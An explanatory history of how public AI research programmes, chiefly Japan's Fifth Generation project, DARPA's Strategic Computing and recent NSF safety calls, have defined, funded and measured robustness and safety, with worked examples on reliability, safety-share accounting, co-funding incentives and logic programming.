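# How large public AI research programmes have treated robustness and safety

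## Public AI programmes and how their safety spending is counted

A public AI programme is a coordinated, government-funded effort to advance artificial intelligence, usually with its own budget and lasting several years. Governments have run large ones since the early 1980s, when Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project (1982) and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began Strategic Computing (1983). The European Union later funded AI work through Horizon 2020, its general research programme for 2014 to 2020. It is hard to say how much of this money went into making AI systems dependable, because the meaning of "safety" has changed over forty years and the total depends heavily on which projects are counted.

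Most programmes go through a similar cycle. An agency first writes a plan, such as DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983. That plan started with demanding military applications and used them to set requirements for machine vision, speech and other technologies. The agency then issues calls, which are public invitations to apply for money on a stated subject. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, posted one such call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Reviewers score the proposals, agency staff pick the winners, and later somebody checks what the projects delivered.

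An agency that wants more safety work can act at any of these points. It can also create an earmark, which is money that projects may spend only on a named purpose, or use co-funding, in which a company or foundation pays part of the cost of publicly funded research. The government's share of that cost is the public funding rate. The 2023 call had two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

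### Reliability, robustness and the other terms

Engineers had terms for dependable software long before anyone spoke of AI safety, and these terms are easy to confuse. The example of an automated car carrying passengers around a city centre helps distinguish them.

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) took this definition from conventional software engineering. Suppose a car, on dry roads in daylight, fails on average once in every 1,000 hours. If the failure rate φ stays constant, reliability over t hours is R(t) = e^(−φt), so the chance of eight hours without failure is e^(−0.008), or 99.2 per cent. Over 1,000 hours it drops to 37 per cent. These figures apply only to dry roads in daylight.

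Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when inputs or conditions differ from those its makers built or trained it for. Camera software that reads road signs, for example, may have to work in snow. The term also covers inputs that an adversary chooses, such as tape stuck on a stop sign so that the software reads it as a speed limit. Usage varies on whether robustness includes such attacks. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, defines robustness similarly but deals with deliberate attacks mainly under security and resilience.

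Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. For example, a specification might require a self-driving car to stop short of any obstacle it has detected 25 metres ahead. At speed s, with reaction time τ and braking deceleration a, the car needs sτ + s²/(2a) metres to stop. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs 7 + 14 = 21 metres. Engineers can test the controller at many speeds. They can also use formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving it correct) to prove that the car stops in time at every permitted speed. But the proof covers only obstacles that the car has detected. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so the learned part of the car, which detects obstacles, is harder to verify than the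 braking rule.

Validation means showing that a system does what its users need, usually by testing it in use. Trial rides might show that the car always stops a metre from the kerb, where a wheelchair user cannot board. In that case the specification is wrong, even though the software meets it exactly.

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe or dependable enough for a stated use. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines as a structured, auditable collection of arguments supported by evidence. The safety argument for the automated parking system in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) has branches for the suitability of the data, the design and training of the neural network, and the tests. Reliability figures, robustness trials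 and proofs can all serve as evidence. Because a case applies only to its stated use, one made for parking at walking pace would not show that the system is safe on a motorway.

Trustworthy AI, a policy term common since about 2019, is much wider. It groups robustness and safety with explainability, fairness, privacy and accountability. NIST has a similar list, with validity and reliability as the base for everything else. For the car, trustworthiness also covers whether its cameras store the faces of passers-by and whether it detects pedestrians equally well whatever their skin colour. Spending has to be counted carefully, because a budget for trustworthy AI can double without any extra money going to robustness.

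### "Safety" in 1983 and in 2023

The requirements for a Strategic Computing system came from its military use, so it was judged by whether it could do that job. The leading form of applied AI at the time was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Its rules might be incomplete or inconsistent, but an engineer could read them. It was natural to evaluate such a program as software engineers would, by asking whether it met its specification and how often it failed.

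A large neural network has no list of rules to read. In its 2023 call, NSF asked for systems that stay robust to extreme events, and for ways of monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. The Computing Community Consortium's *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation* adds that safety may require researchers to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find behaviour that external tests would miss. Applicants also had to specify their safety guarantees precisely and support them with rigorous analysis, experiments or mathematical proof. The demand for proof would have been familiar to an engineer in 1983, but searching inside a trained model for unexpected behaviour would have seemed much stranger.

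Still, the break is smaller than it may appear from public debate, where AI safety often means preventing human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large research databases in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the arguments about superintelligent machines.

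That ranking partly reflects the search method. One of the three safety-related search terms was "robust", which favoured robustness papers, and the search missed most preprints and the online forums where researchers discuss extreme risks. The review therefore cannot establish the true proportions, but it does show that a large body of mostly peer-reviewed work has safe AI as its stated motive and addresses problems familiar to reliability engineers.

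Researchers disagree about whether such work ought to count as AI safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, described the term as "a fuzzy catch-all" in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes three conceptions of the field. The Safety Conception includes research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly or wholly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes research that uses the tools of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing how likely they are. A project on detecting pedestrians in snow counts under the Safety and Engineering Conceptions but not the Catastrophic one. A philosophical paper on whether a superhuman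 planner would resist shutdown counts under all but the Engineering Conception.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, a broad definition of AI safety. They argue that the field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom policymakers consult, so a narrow definition can sideline useful work on bias or privacy without anyone weighing its merits. They answer the worry that their definition includes everything by arguing that much research on power and legitimacy, for example, has little to do with reducing harm and so falls outside it.

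The definitions reflect a disagreement about priorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints. According to the Distraction Argument, concern with unlikely extreme risks takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. The opposing Scoping Argument is that calls for justice or inclusivity may be too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. In a network of authors from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups.

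With a broad definition, though, an agency can meet a safety target by relabelling work it would have funded anyway. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) puts general robustness and uncertainty research in a separate class so that ordinary gains in reliability do not count as safety. But under a narrow definition, the programmes of the 1980s would score close to zero, whatever they spent on verification. A comparison across four decades therefore has to start with a broad definition and then break down the spending by type of work.

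### Computing a safety share

A programme's safety share is the fraction of its AI research money that goes to safety-related research, under a stated way of labelling projects. To compute it, somebody lists the projects, labels each from its description and adds up the money. *Trust Issues*, a count of NSF grants by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), used a random sample and gave each grant a primary focus and, where it seemed right, further ones.

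Suppose a hypothetical AI programme has a budget of 100 million, within a computing budget of 400 million. Projects mainly about safety receive 6 million. Projects at least partly about safety receive 18 million, including that 6 million. Projects whose text mentions safety at all receive 60 million, including the 18 million.

| What counts as safety money | Amount | Share of AI money (100 million) | Share of computing money (400 million) |
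|---|---|---|---|
| Projects mainly about safety | 6 million | 6% | 1.5% |
| The same, plus half of each partly relevant project | 12 million | 12% | 3% |
| All projects at least partly about safety | 18 million | 18% | 4.5% |
| All projects that mention safety | 60 million | 60% | 15% |

The highest figure is forty times the lowest, though both describe the same spending. The 60 per cent figure is close to worthless as a measure of research, because applicants will write "safety" into their proposals once reviewers reward the word, and the figure can rise without any change in the work. The 6 per cent figure undercounts, because it leaves out every project that built a better vision system and spent a third of its effort on making the system robust. Half-weighting is a fair compromise in principle, but hardly any project reports how its effort was divided, so the weight of one half is a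 guess.

The total also depends on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, includes work on adversarial inputs but leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. FAS included privacy in its count of trustworthy AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm in settings without an adversary, so the tape on the stop sign would count as security. Paper counts suggest how much the definition matters. Silva and Oduro reclassified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and only 27.3 per cent met their own narrower definition. They placed most of the others in reliability or general machine learning.

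Even with an agreed definition, readers differ over how central safety is to a project. Silva and Oduro had two language models judge whether the safety or ethics concern in each paper was a real goal or a side note. The models agreed on 85 per cent of papers, but most papers received the same label, so much of that agreement could have come from chance. The usual chance-corrected score was a moderate 0.46 out of 1, while a measure less sensitive to lopsided labels gave 0.79. Deciding whether a project is "mainly" or "partly" about safety is unlikely to be any easier.

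Sampling also adds noise. If 6 grants in a random sample of 100 are about safety, the true proportion could plausibly be between about 3 and 12 per cent. A rise from 6 to 9 per cent between two such yearly samples may therefore be due to chance.

The share of spending that goes to safety also depends on the total used as the denominator. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts the foundation's AI spending in fiscal year 2021 at $701.78 million, including $344.00 million from its computing directorate. Suppose the directorate had spent $20 million on safety and the rest of the foundation nothing. Safety would then make up 5.8 per cent of the directorate's AI spending and 2.8 per cent of the foundation's. Both figures would be correct, but neither would be comparable with a share of all computing research, which is sometimes the only total that survives from older programmes. The AI total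 is also uncertain. NSF notes that its figures may overlap with other topics, and *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), on AI in US federal grants, warns that agencies can have limited visibility into what their grantees do. A hospital project that uses machine learning, for example, may never be counted in the AI budget.

According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, AI safety research grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2 per cent of AI articles, because the rest of AI research was growing too. Silva and Oduro, who used a narrower definition but measured the share of papers at only ten leading conferences, found a rise from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Both figures are shares of papers, which vary in cost, so neither measures government spending.

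### How co-funding selects projects

Before anyone can count a safety project, somebody has to propose it, and where firms pay part of the cost they will propose the projects that suit them. Let c be the cost of a project, r the public funding rate and v the firm's private gain. The firm pays (1 − r)c and receives v, so it joins if

v ≥ (1 − r)c.

The firm does not count the benefit to everybody else when it decides whether to join. For example, a shared set of test scenes for automated cars in snow might cost 1 million and bring 0.3 million to the firm and 2 million to society as a whole. If the subsidy covers half the cost (r = 0.5), the firm would have to pay 0.5 million for a gain of 0.3 million, so it declines and a project worth twice its cost does not happen. At r = 0.9 the firm pays only 0.1 million, so it joins. The tipping point is r = 1 − v/c, where v is the firm's own benefit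 and c is the project's total cost, which gives 0.7 here.

A project on smoother rides also costs 1 million, with a private gain of 0.8 million and a social gain of 1.1 million. At r = 0.5, the firm joins. A programme that pays half the cost of every project therefore gets this one, with a net social benefit of 0.1 million, and misses the snow project, with a net benefit of 1 million. The reviewers may not be at fault, since the snow project never reached them. If v is larger than c, the firm would have gone ahead without the subsidy, which may then lead to no new work.

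At a higher rate, the same public money supports less research. With 100 million of public money, a programme can support 200 million of research at r = 0.5 but only about 111 million at r = 0.9. The condition is a simplification, because a firm has to guess v in advance and will also consider paperwork and sharing results with rivals. For a charitable foundation, v is the value it places on the result, so a foundation shifts the selection towards its own priorities rather than towards profit.

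Safety work has a high private gain when the firm cannot sell without it. If a regulator will not certify the car without an assurance case, the evidence is worth access to the whole market. Liability also raises the private gain, because a manufacturer that has to pay for crashes saves money on each one it prevents. If new liability rules raised the firm's gain from the snow project to 0.6 million, it would join at r = 0.5 with no change in the subsidy.

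A company gains little from safety research when the harm at issue falls on people who cannot trace it or sue, when that harm is rare or far off, or when rivals can use the results for free. It may even lose if the research turns up a reason to delay a product. Roytburg and Miller argue that profit depends more directly on what a system can do than on restraint, and FAS suggests that industry may have too little incentive to pursue many lines of trustworthy AI research. CSET considers grants the most suitable form of US government funding for foundational work that has high social value but that private investors may avoid because of the risk. But neglect by industry does not by itself justify funding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that a funder should ask how promising the research is, whether it could do harm, and whether the institution is well placed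 to support it.

An earmark does not solve the problem by itself. If a programme reserves 6 million for safety but pays only half of each project's cost, firms will tend to propose safety work that certification or liability already makes worthwhile for them. The programme's safety share will still be 6 per cent.

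## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1995

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for logical reasoning. The main project ended in March 1993, and a smaller follow-on ran until March 1995. The project alarmed Japan's competitors and helped prompt DARPA's Strategic Computing and Britain's Alvey programme. Its researchers wrote nearly all their software in logic programming languages, and some of them expected this to make the software more reliable and quicker to write.

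### The machine, the institute and the money

Planning began in 1979, when a committee from industry, universities and government held the first of more than a hundred meetings. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders, summarised the committee's proposals in *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), published by JIPDEC, a non-profit computing centre that had organised the early studies. The new computer would use about a thousand processors at once to draw conclusions from facts and rules stored in a knowledge base. A logic programming language, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them, would sit between the hardware and the software.

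The committee wanted the machine to make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. Furukawa's summary has no comparable target for how often the machine or its programs could fail.

In 1982 MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the research. It started with about 40 researchers, according to Michard (1992). Uchida (1994) recorded in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that ICOT had 90 researchers by fiscal year 1991, and that another 500 people worked on the project under subcontract in companies and software houses. Most of ICOT's own staff were on loan from computer manufacturers.

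| Stage | Fiscal years | Main task | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8.3 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 21.6 |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype and its evaluation | 24.3 |
| Follow-on | 1993–94 | Moving the software to ordinary machines | 2.6 |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives a total of 54.15 billion yen for the main project. Furukawa's figures for the three stages add up to 54.2 billion, although the total printed on the same chart is 54.6 billion. The dollar figure is much less certain. Ishikawa's $416.54 million implies a single rate of 130 yen to the dollar. Furukawa converted each year separately, at 215 yen to the dollar in the early years and 140 at the end, and those yearly figures add up to about $327 million. The choice of exchange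 rates alone could therefore throw off a comparison with an American programme by about a quarter.

The published budget is broken down by year and stage, with no separate figures for verification, debugging or theorem proving, so it does not show what share went to safety. It is also unclear how much of the total budget should count as AI spending. Much of the money went into processors and operating systems, which a strict count of AI research would leave out. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned online history, ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, maintained that this was neither an AI project nor an expert-system project, though it was close to both.

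### Logic and the software crisis

In the early 1980s MITI was worried about a "software crisis", by which it mainly meant a shortage of labour. H. Kinoshita, its senior official for the computer industry, gave a keynote at the project's 1984 conference. According to KubeDojo, Kinoshita forecast a large shortage of software staff by 1990, and Furukawa complained that software productivity lagged behind hardware. Both concerns were about producing enough software rather than about its reliability as such.

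The problems of productivity and reliability overlap. *Research Trends in Technology for High-Reliability Software* (Watari, 2003), a later Japanese government review, repeated an estimate that testing takes over half of the working hours in a development project. A language that prevented errors would save much of that labour. This overlap probably best explains how reliability entered the project. MITI wanted more software from fewer people, and logic programming offered a theory of why that software might also be correct.

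The project's conferences included work on the theory. ICOT's *FGCS'84 Proceedings* (1984) include a paper by Sato and Tamaki on deriving logic programs by transformation, and one by Fujita, Tanaka and Moto-oka on specifying hardware in temporal logic, which can express what must hold at different times. They also include Hoare and Roscoe's "Programs as Executable Predicates". A predicate is a statement that is true or false of particular things. If a program is a predicate about its inputs and outputs, showing that it meets a specification becomes a problem in logic. Tony Hoare, a British pioneer of program verification, returned to the idea in an invited lecture listed in ICOT's *FGCS'92 Conference Report* (1992).

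But very little in the 1984 programme was explicitly about dependability. None of the 62 submitted papers has "reliability", "verification" or "debugging" in its title, and only the last paper in the volume has "quality". Titles are a crude guide to contents, but these suggest that the researchers saw correctness as a property of logic itself and seldom as a separate subject with its own measurements.

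The clearest claim about reliability came from outside ICOT, from Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning who had spoken at the project's first conference in 1981. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) counted the efficient production of reliable software in logic among the project's main results.

### A program that joins two lists

A small program shows why this was an attractive idea. In Prolog, the logic language with which the project began, two lines are enough to join one list to another:

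```
append([], Ys, Ys).
append([X|Xs], Ys, [X|Zs]) :- append(Xs, Ys, Zs).
```

Here `append(A, B, C)` means that C is list A followed by list B. The empty list is `[]`, `[X|Xs]` is a list with first item X and remaining items Xs, and `:-` means "if". The first line means that the empty list followed by Ys is just Ys. The second means that if Xs followed by Ys is Zs, then adding X to the front of Xs also adds X to the front of Zs. The program is therefore a reasonable definition of joining two lists.

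To join [1,2] to [3], the computer uses the second rule to set aside 1, then again to set aside 2. The first list is now empty, so the first rule gives [3]. Putting back 2 gives [2,3], and then putting back 1 gives [1,2,3].

Suppose an engineer wants to verify that the result is always as long as the two inputs combined. Under the first rule, the inputs have lengths 0 and n, and the result has length n. Under the second rule, if the claim holds for Xs, Ys and Zs, it still holds after the rule adds one item to both the first list and the result. The claim is therefore true for every finite list. In a conventional language, the engineer might also have to track a loop counter and memory whose contents change as the program runs.

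The same two lines can work backwards. Given [1,2], Prolog finds all three pairs of lists that join to make it: [] and [1,2], [1] and [2], and [1,2] and []. It does this by backtracking, which means trying one rule, then going back and trying the other.

Joining lists is an unusually easy example. A sorted list is a rearrangement of the original with its items in order, and Prolog can run that definition by trying every rearrangement, of which a list of ten items has 3,628,800. A useful sorting program needs a faster method, and someone then has to show that it gives the answers the definition requires. ICOT's research on program transformation addressed this problem by rewriting programs in steps that preserve their meaning. Validation might still show that users wanted something else, such as a program that removes duplicates.

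The parallel machines posed the larger difficulty. Furukawa called it a serious problem that Prolog lacked concurrency, the means to describe many processes that run together and exchange data. Kazunori Ueda at ICOT designed a replacement, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which became the core of KL1, the language of the project's parallel computers. Each GHC rule has a guard, the part before a vertical bar, which determines whether the rule applies. Once the computer passes the bar, it commits to that rule and permanently abandons the others. If the guard needs data that has not arrived, the call waits.

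There are good reasons for this. An operating system cannot backtrack over a page that it has already sent to the printer. In GHC, the list program becomes:

```
append([], Ys, Zs)     :- true | Zs = Ys.
append([X|Xs], Ys, Zs) :- true | Zs = [X|Rest], append(Xs, Ys, Rest).
```

The program still joins [1,2] to [3], because the first list is either empty or not, so only one rule can fit. But it no longer runs backwards, because when the first list is unknown, both rules wait for it and the program never returns an answer.

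A programmer who wants to split lists has to write another program:

```
split(Zs, Front, Back)     :- true | Front = [], Back = Zs.
split([Z|Zs], Front, Back) :- true | Front = [Z|Rest], split(Zs, Rest, Back).
```

Both rules are true statements about splitting a list. Suppose the computer has to split [1,2] so that the back part is [2]. The front part must then be [1], and the computer can find this by using the second rule and then the first. But both rules fit at the start. If the computer commits to the first, the back part has to be [1,2], which contradicts the request, so the computation fails. Prolog would go back and try the second rule.

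A Prolog search that ends without an answer shows that none follows from the rules, but a GHC program can also fail because it committed to a wrong choice. Any answers it gives still follow from the rules, so the logical reading keeps some of its value. But anyone verifying the program must also show that it never commits to a bad choice or waits for data that never arrives. A programmer can add tests to the guards to prevent this, but each test takes the program a little further from the plain definition. Bibel conceded that KL1 was not a purely logical language but thought it was the best compromise available at the time.

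### Provers, debugging and the evidence for reliability

Furukawa classified theorem proving and program transformation as part of the project's basic research in AI and software engineering. The most successful prover was MGTP, the Model Generation Theorem Prover. To prove a claim, a prover of this kind assumes it is false and tries to construct a model, a situation in which that assumption and all the given rules hold. When a rule allows several possibilities, the prover tries each as a separate case. If every case ends in a contradiction, the claim must be true.

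Separate processors can take separate cases, but nobody knows beforehand how large each case will be, so the program has to share out the work as it runs. The MGTP team got this working in late 1991. Uchida, who worked at ICOT, reported that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and he called MGTP the fastest prover of its kind in the world. During the follow-on project, MGTP also settled some open problems about quasigroups. The multiplication table of a finite quasigroup is a square grid in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column, and mathematicians ask whether grids with certain further properties exist.

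These were real results in automated reasoning, but proving theorems about quasigroups does not verify software. The closest work to software verification was MENDELS ZONE, a system that applied MGTP to program synthesis, the derivation of a program from its specification. In 1992 Bibel described this use as only beginning to emerge. Another system, HELIC-II, used MGTP to apply legal rules to criminal cases.

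When ICOT later moved KL1 to ordinary computers, it built functions for debugging and for monitoring parallel programs into the new system. But the first experimental version, planned for April 1993, had no debugging aids, and JIPDEC described it as suitable only for specialists in implementing programming languages.

Bibel's evidence for the software's reliability was that ICOT had produced a great deal of it in about two and a half years, and that the large systems ran without problems in demonstrations. PIMOS, the operating system for the parallel machines, had about 133,000 lines of code. Writing so much parallel software so quickly would have been impressive in any language, but trouble-free demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. If the failure rate is constant, eight hours without a failure are still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a system that fails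 every 2.7 hours on average. Demonstrators also tend to choose inputs that they know will work.

Bibel went further and took the project as proof that logic improves software production "by orders of magnitude". But he cited no trial in which comparable teams wrote the same system in KL1 and in a conventional language, so the speed could equally have come from good engineers, a clear plan or having few outside users to satisfy. Quixote, ICOT's language for representing complex knowledge, also provides some evidence against his claim. It was first implemented in KL1, and Uchida admitted that its complexity had left both performance and stability unsatisfactory.

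### The foreign evaluators and the closed machines

Bibel was one of several foreign researchers who assessed the project at a workshop in June 1992, and the panel was hardly neutral. ICOT wrote in its *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) that it expected comments from overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". Bibel judged the project an outstanding success but acknowledged that readers might consider him biased. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Clark (1992) recalled that during visits in 1983 he, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro had helped convince ICOT to use a concurrent logic language, and two of the three were among the evaluators in 1992.

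Shapiro (1992) described the workshop as "a well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with one speaker after another praising the project and urging the ministry to keep ICOT open. The speakers' criticisms therefore deserve more weight than their praise.

The main complaint was that ICOT had written most of its software for its own machines, first the PSI workstations and later the Parallel Inference Machines. Haridi and Sundstrom argued in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that this had effectively prevented other researchers from sharing the results and cost ICOT early feedback. ICOT lent out some machines, but the recipients made little effective use of them. Shapiro reported that everyone at the workshop seemed to agree that the closed hardware had reduced the software's impact.

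For most of the decade few outsiders could run ICOT's software, so the claim that logic had made it dependable went largely untested. Outsiders find faults that developers miss, partly because they use a program in ways its developers never intended. The two Swedish evaluators also noted that ICOT could not make effective use of much of its early work on natural language and constraints after it moved from Prolog-based languages to KL1.

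Shapiro's own criticism was about validation, although he did not use the word. He wrote that ICOT's applications had shown that parallel logic programming was practical but had not shown that it was superior, because ICOT had developed them "in an artificial setup". He wanted people who needed an application to build it themselves. He proposed 50 research grants of about 10 million yen a year each, for a total of 500 million yen a year, or about 7 per cent of the project's 1991 budget.

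MITI instead funded the two-year follow-on. Its main product was KLIC, which translates KL1 into C so that it can run on Unix computers. ICOT had begun giving away its software in August 1992. By late 1994, more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files, and dozens of universities were using KLIC for teaching. Access had improved, but only after the main project had ended, and with a budget of only 1.3 billion yen a year.

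The Fifth Generation project does not seem to have changed how Japanese industry checked its software. Watari wrote in 2003 that software reliability technology had made no major progress since the mainframe era. The checking tools Watari singled out, SPIN, SMV and PVS, all came from American laboratories.

### What the companies contributed

MITI covered the whole research budget. The companies had a part in the joint investment that founded ICOT, but the yearly budgets do not include their contribution. After the founding, they mainly supplied people, and they received public money as subcontractors. The public funding rate in the co-funding condition was thus 1, so a firm had no cash contribution to recover and could accept research with almost no private gain. It did give up the time of the engineers it lent, usually for about four years.

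This left the scientific direction largely to ICOT. Clark's account shows that the choice of a concurrent logic language came out of discussions between ICOT's researchers and foreign academics. Companies still had a voice. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992) reports meeting two industry representatives who sat on ICOT's technical board. But none of Bibel, Shapiro or the two Swedish evaluators described a company pressing for or blocking verification work.

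The companies' influence is easier to see in staffing. When ICOT planned the follow-on, it could not settle its detailed research topics until it knew which researchers their employers would let stay. Many had been there for four or five years, longer than the normal rotation. Haridi and Sundstrom thought regular rotation spread skills through industry but conflicted with good science, which needed experienced people to stay. They also thought the fixed ten-year plan had pushed ICOT towards building the promised prototypes in the last four years, at the expense of new research.

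*Report on FGCS Project*, H. Gallaire's evaluation for the workshop, noted that manufacturers had at least supplied staff and worked as subcontractors, but left open whether ICOT had done enough to win their true support. A high-level committee that MITI set up near the end of the project concluded that the results were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. With no large market in prospect, the manufacturers had little commercial reason to pay for evidence that the software was reliable.

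## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

Strategic Computing was a DARPA programme to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and to demonstrate them in military vehicles, cockpits and command centres. Alarm in Congress about Japan's project helped DARPA get the money. In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, Roland and Shiman (2002) put the extra spending on computer research at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. They concluded that the programme had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA wanted machines that could cope with the unexpected, but it planned much less carefully how to show that they could.

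### A radar that lost four aircraft

In its October 1983 plan, DARPA described a computer-controlled radar that had failed in a recent war. Its designers meant it to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre and to ignore decoys. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four.

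The radar failed because it pointed at the aircraft's average position, which does not change when four aircraft fly apart at equal speed in evenly spaced directions. At 300 metres per second, each is 3 kilometres from that point after ten seconds, and the radar is pointing at empty sky. The fix was logically simple, but the troops had no way to enter it. Engineers at home took several days to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown out to the radars.

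This was a failure of robustness, because an adversary had chosen an input the designers had not expected. DARPA blamed the inflexible logic of existing computers and proposed replacing them with more adaptable machines. It similarly said that vision had to be "robust enough" to recognise objects in shadow, partly hidden or seen from a new angle. DARPA therefore treated robustness as something better AI would provide, so almost any advance in AI could count as progress towards it.

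Expert systems were central to this hope. DARPA wrote that they were not "black boxes", because they could explain the reasoning behind a decision and people could quickly change their rules. Suppose the radar had followed a rule to track the middle of any group of aircraft. An operator could have asked why it was pointing at empty space, found the rule and replaced it that afternoon instead of waiting several days.

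But an explanation of this kind lists only the rules the program used, so it cannot show that a rule is missing, and the operator would probably not have asked for one until the aircraft were gone. Explanations could also be too long to use. DARPA estimated that the navigation system for a self-driving vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and would apply rules 7,000 times a second. A full account of ten seconds' driving would list 70,000 steps, so someone would have to summarise it, and the summary might leave out the step that mattered. DARPA returned to the problem decades later in its explainable AI programme.

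Making systems easy to change also weakens the evidence from testing. The several days' delay with the radar had included a test of the new software. In the planned cockpit system, each aircraft's computer would automatically pass some of what it had learned to the others. The planned naval system would revise its own rules after each phase of a battle. Testing one version of the rules provides little evidence about the next if nobody knows which changes matter. An automatic exchange could also spread a bad rule as fast as a good one.

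### What the budget paid for

DARPA estimated that the programme would cost about $600 million in its first five years, but gave a breakdown only for the first three.

| Heading (millions of dollars) | Fiscal 1984 | Fiscal 1985 | Fiscal 1986 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 | 48 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 | 159 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 | 79 |
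| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 | 295 |

None of these headings is for verification or testing, so the share spent on safety cannot be calculated from the summary. The technology base, with 54 per cent of the money, covered vision, speech, natural language, expert systems, computer architecture and microelectronics, but it did not include verification as a separate subject either. Theorem proving appears in the plan, but as one way a machine might reason.

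The plan provided for evaluation. Engineers would check new chips against their specifications and compare competing computers on standard tasks. The requirements of the military applications would set the standard for vision, speech and the other functions. The armed services would then judge the finished applications by their usual methods. They would test the Pilot's Associate, a system to advise fighter pilots, by measuring combat performance with and without it on instrumented flight ranges.

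This last test is good because it compares the new system with the alternative, but it mainly measures average benefit. If the system completed 300 mock combats without giving dangerous advice, it could still give such advice in as many as 1 in 100 combats, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The programme set more exact targets for hardware than for AI. Some circuits for use in space had to work after up to 50 million rads of radiation. The speech objectives for 1986 included a robustness requirement, recognition of 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise, but the list of objectives set no maximum error rate. One exception was the software for reading military text, which had to retrieve relevant information with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

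Industry's role also differed from the co-funding model, because DARPA planned to share costs only with the armed services. Companies would carry out the military applications under contract, drawing on university research, and DARPA hoped they would then use the technology in their own products. By the end of 1985, according to Roland and Shiman, the programme had 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry. Firms had no share of the cost to recover, but they had to win contracts and then satisfy DARPA, so the contract terms mattered greatly.

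### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's leaders disagreed about whether to build applications. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to develop broad technologies, while Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted specific machines that Congress and the military could understand. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought Cooper was imposing NASA's way of working on DARPA, but the applications did help win over the people who controlled the budget.

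The most visible application was the Autonomous Land Vehicle. DARPA imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross up to 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In August 1984 it gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally scheduled. Roland and Shiman suggest that it may have wanted results in time for congressional budget hearings.

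The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box about three metres high with a video camera on top. One program, Vision, searched each image for the edges of the road and calculated a line of points along its centre. A second, Reasoning, compared those points with earlier ones and estimated a path. A third, Control, steered the vehicle. If the points looked unreliable, Reasoning could use stored data instead.

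In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, about a slow walking pace, and drove 870 metres of the course (86 per cent) under visual control. The Reasoning subsystem overrode the Vision subsystem 18 times, mostly for less than a metre. DARPA had allowed the vehicle to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance, but banned the override for the next demonstration, in November.

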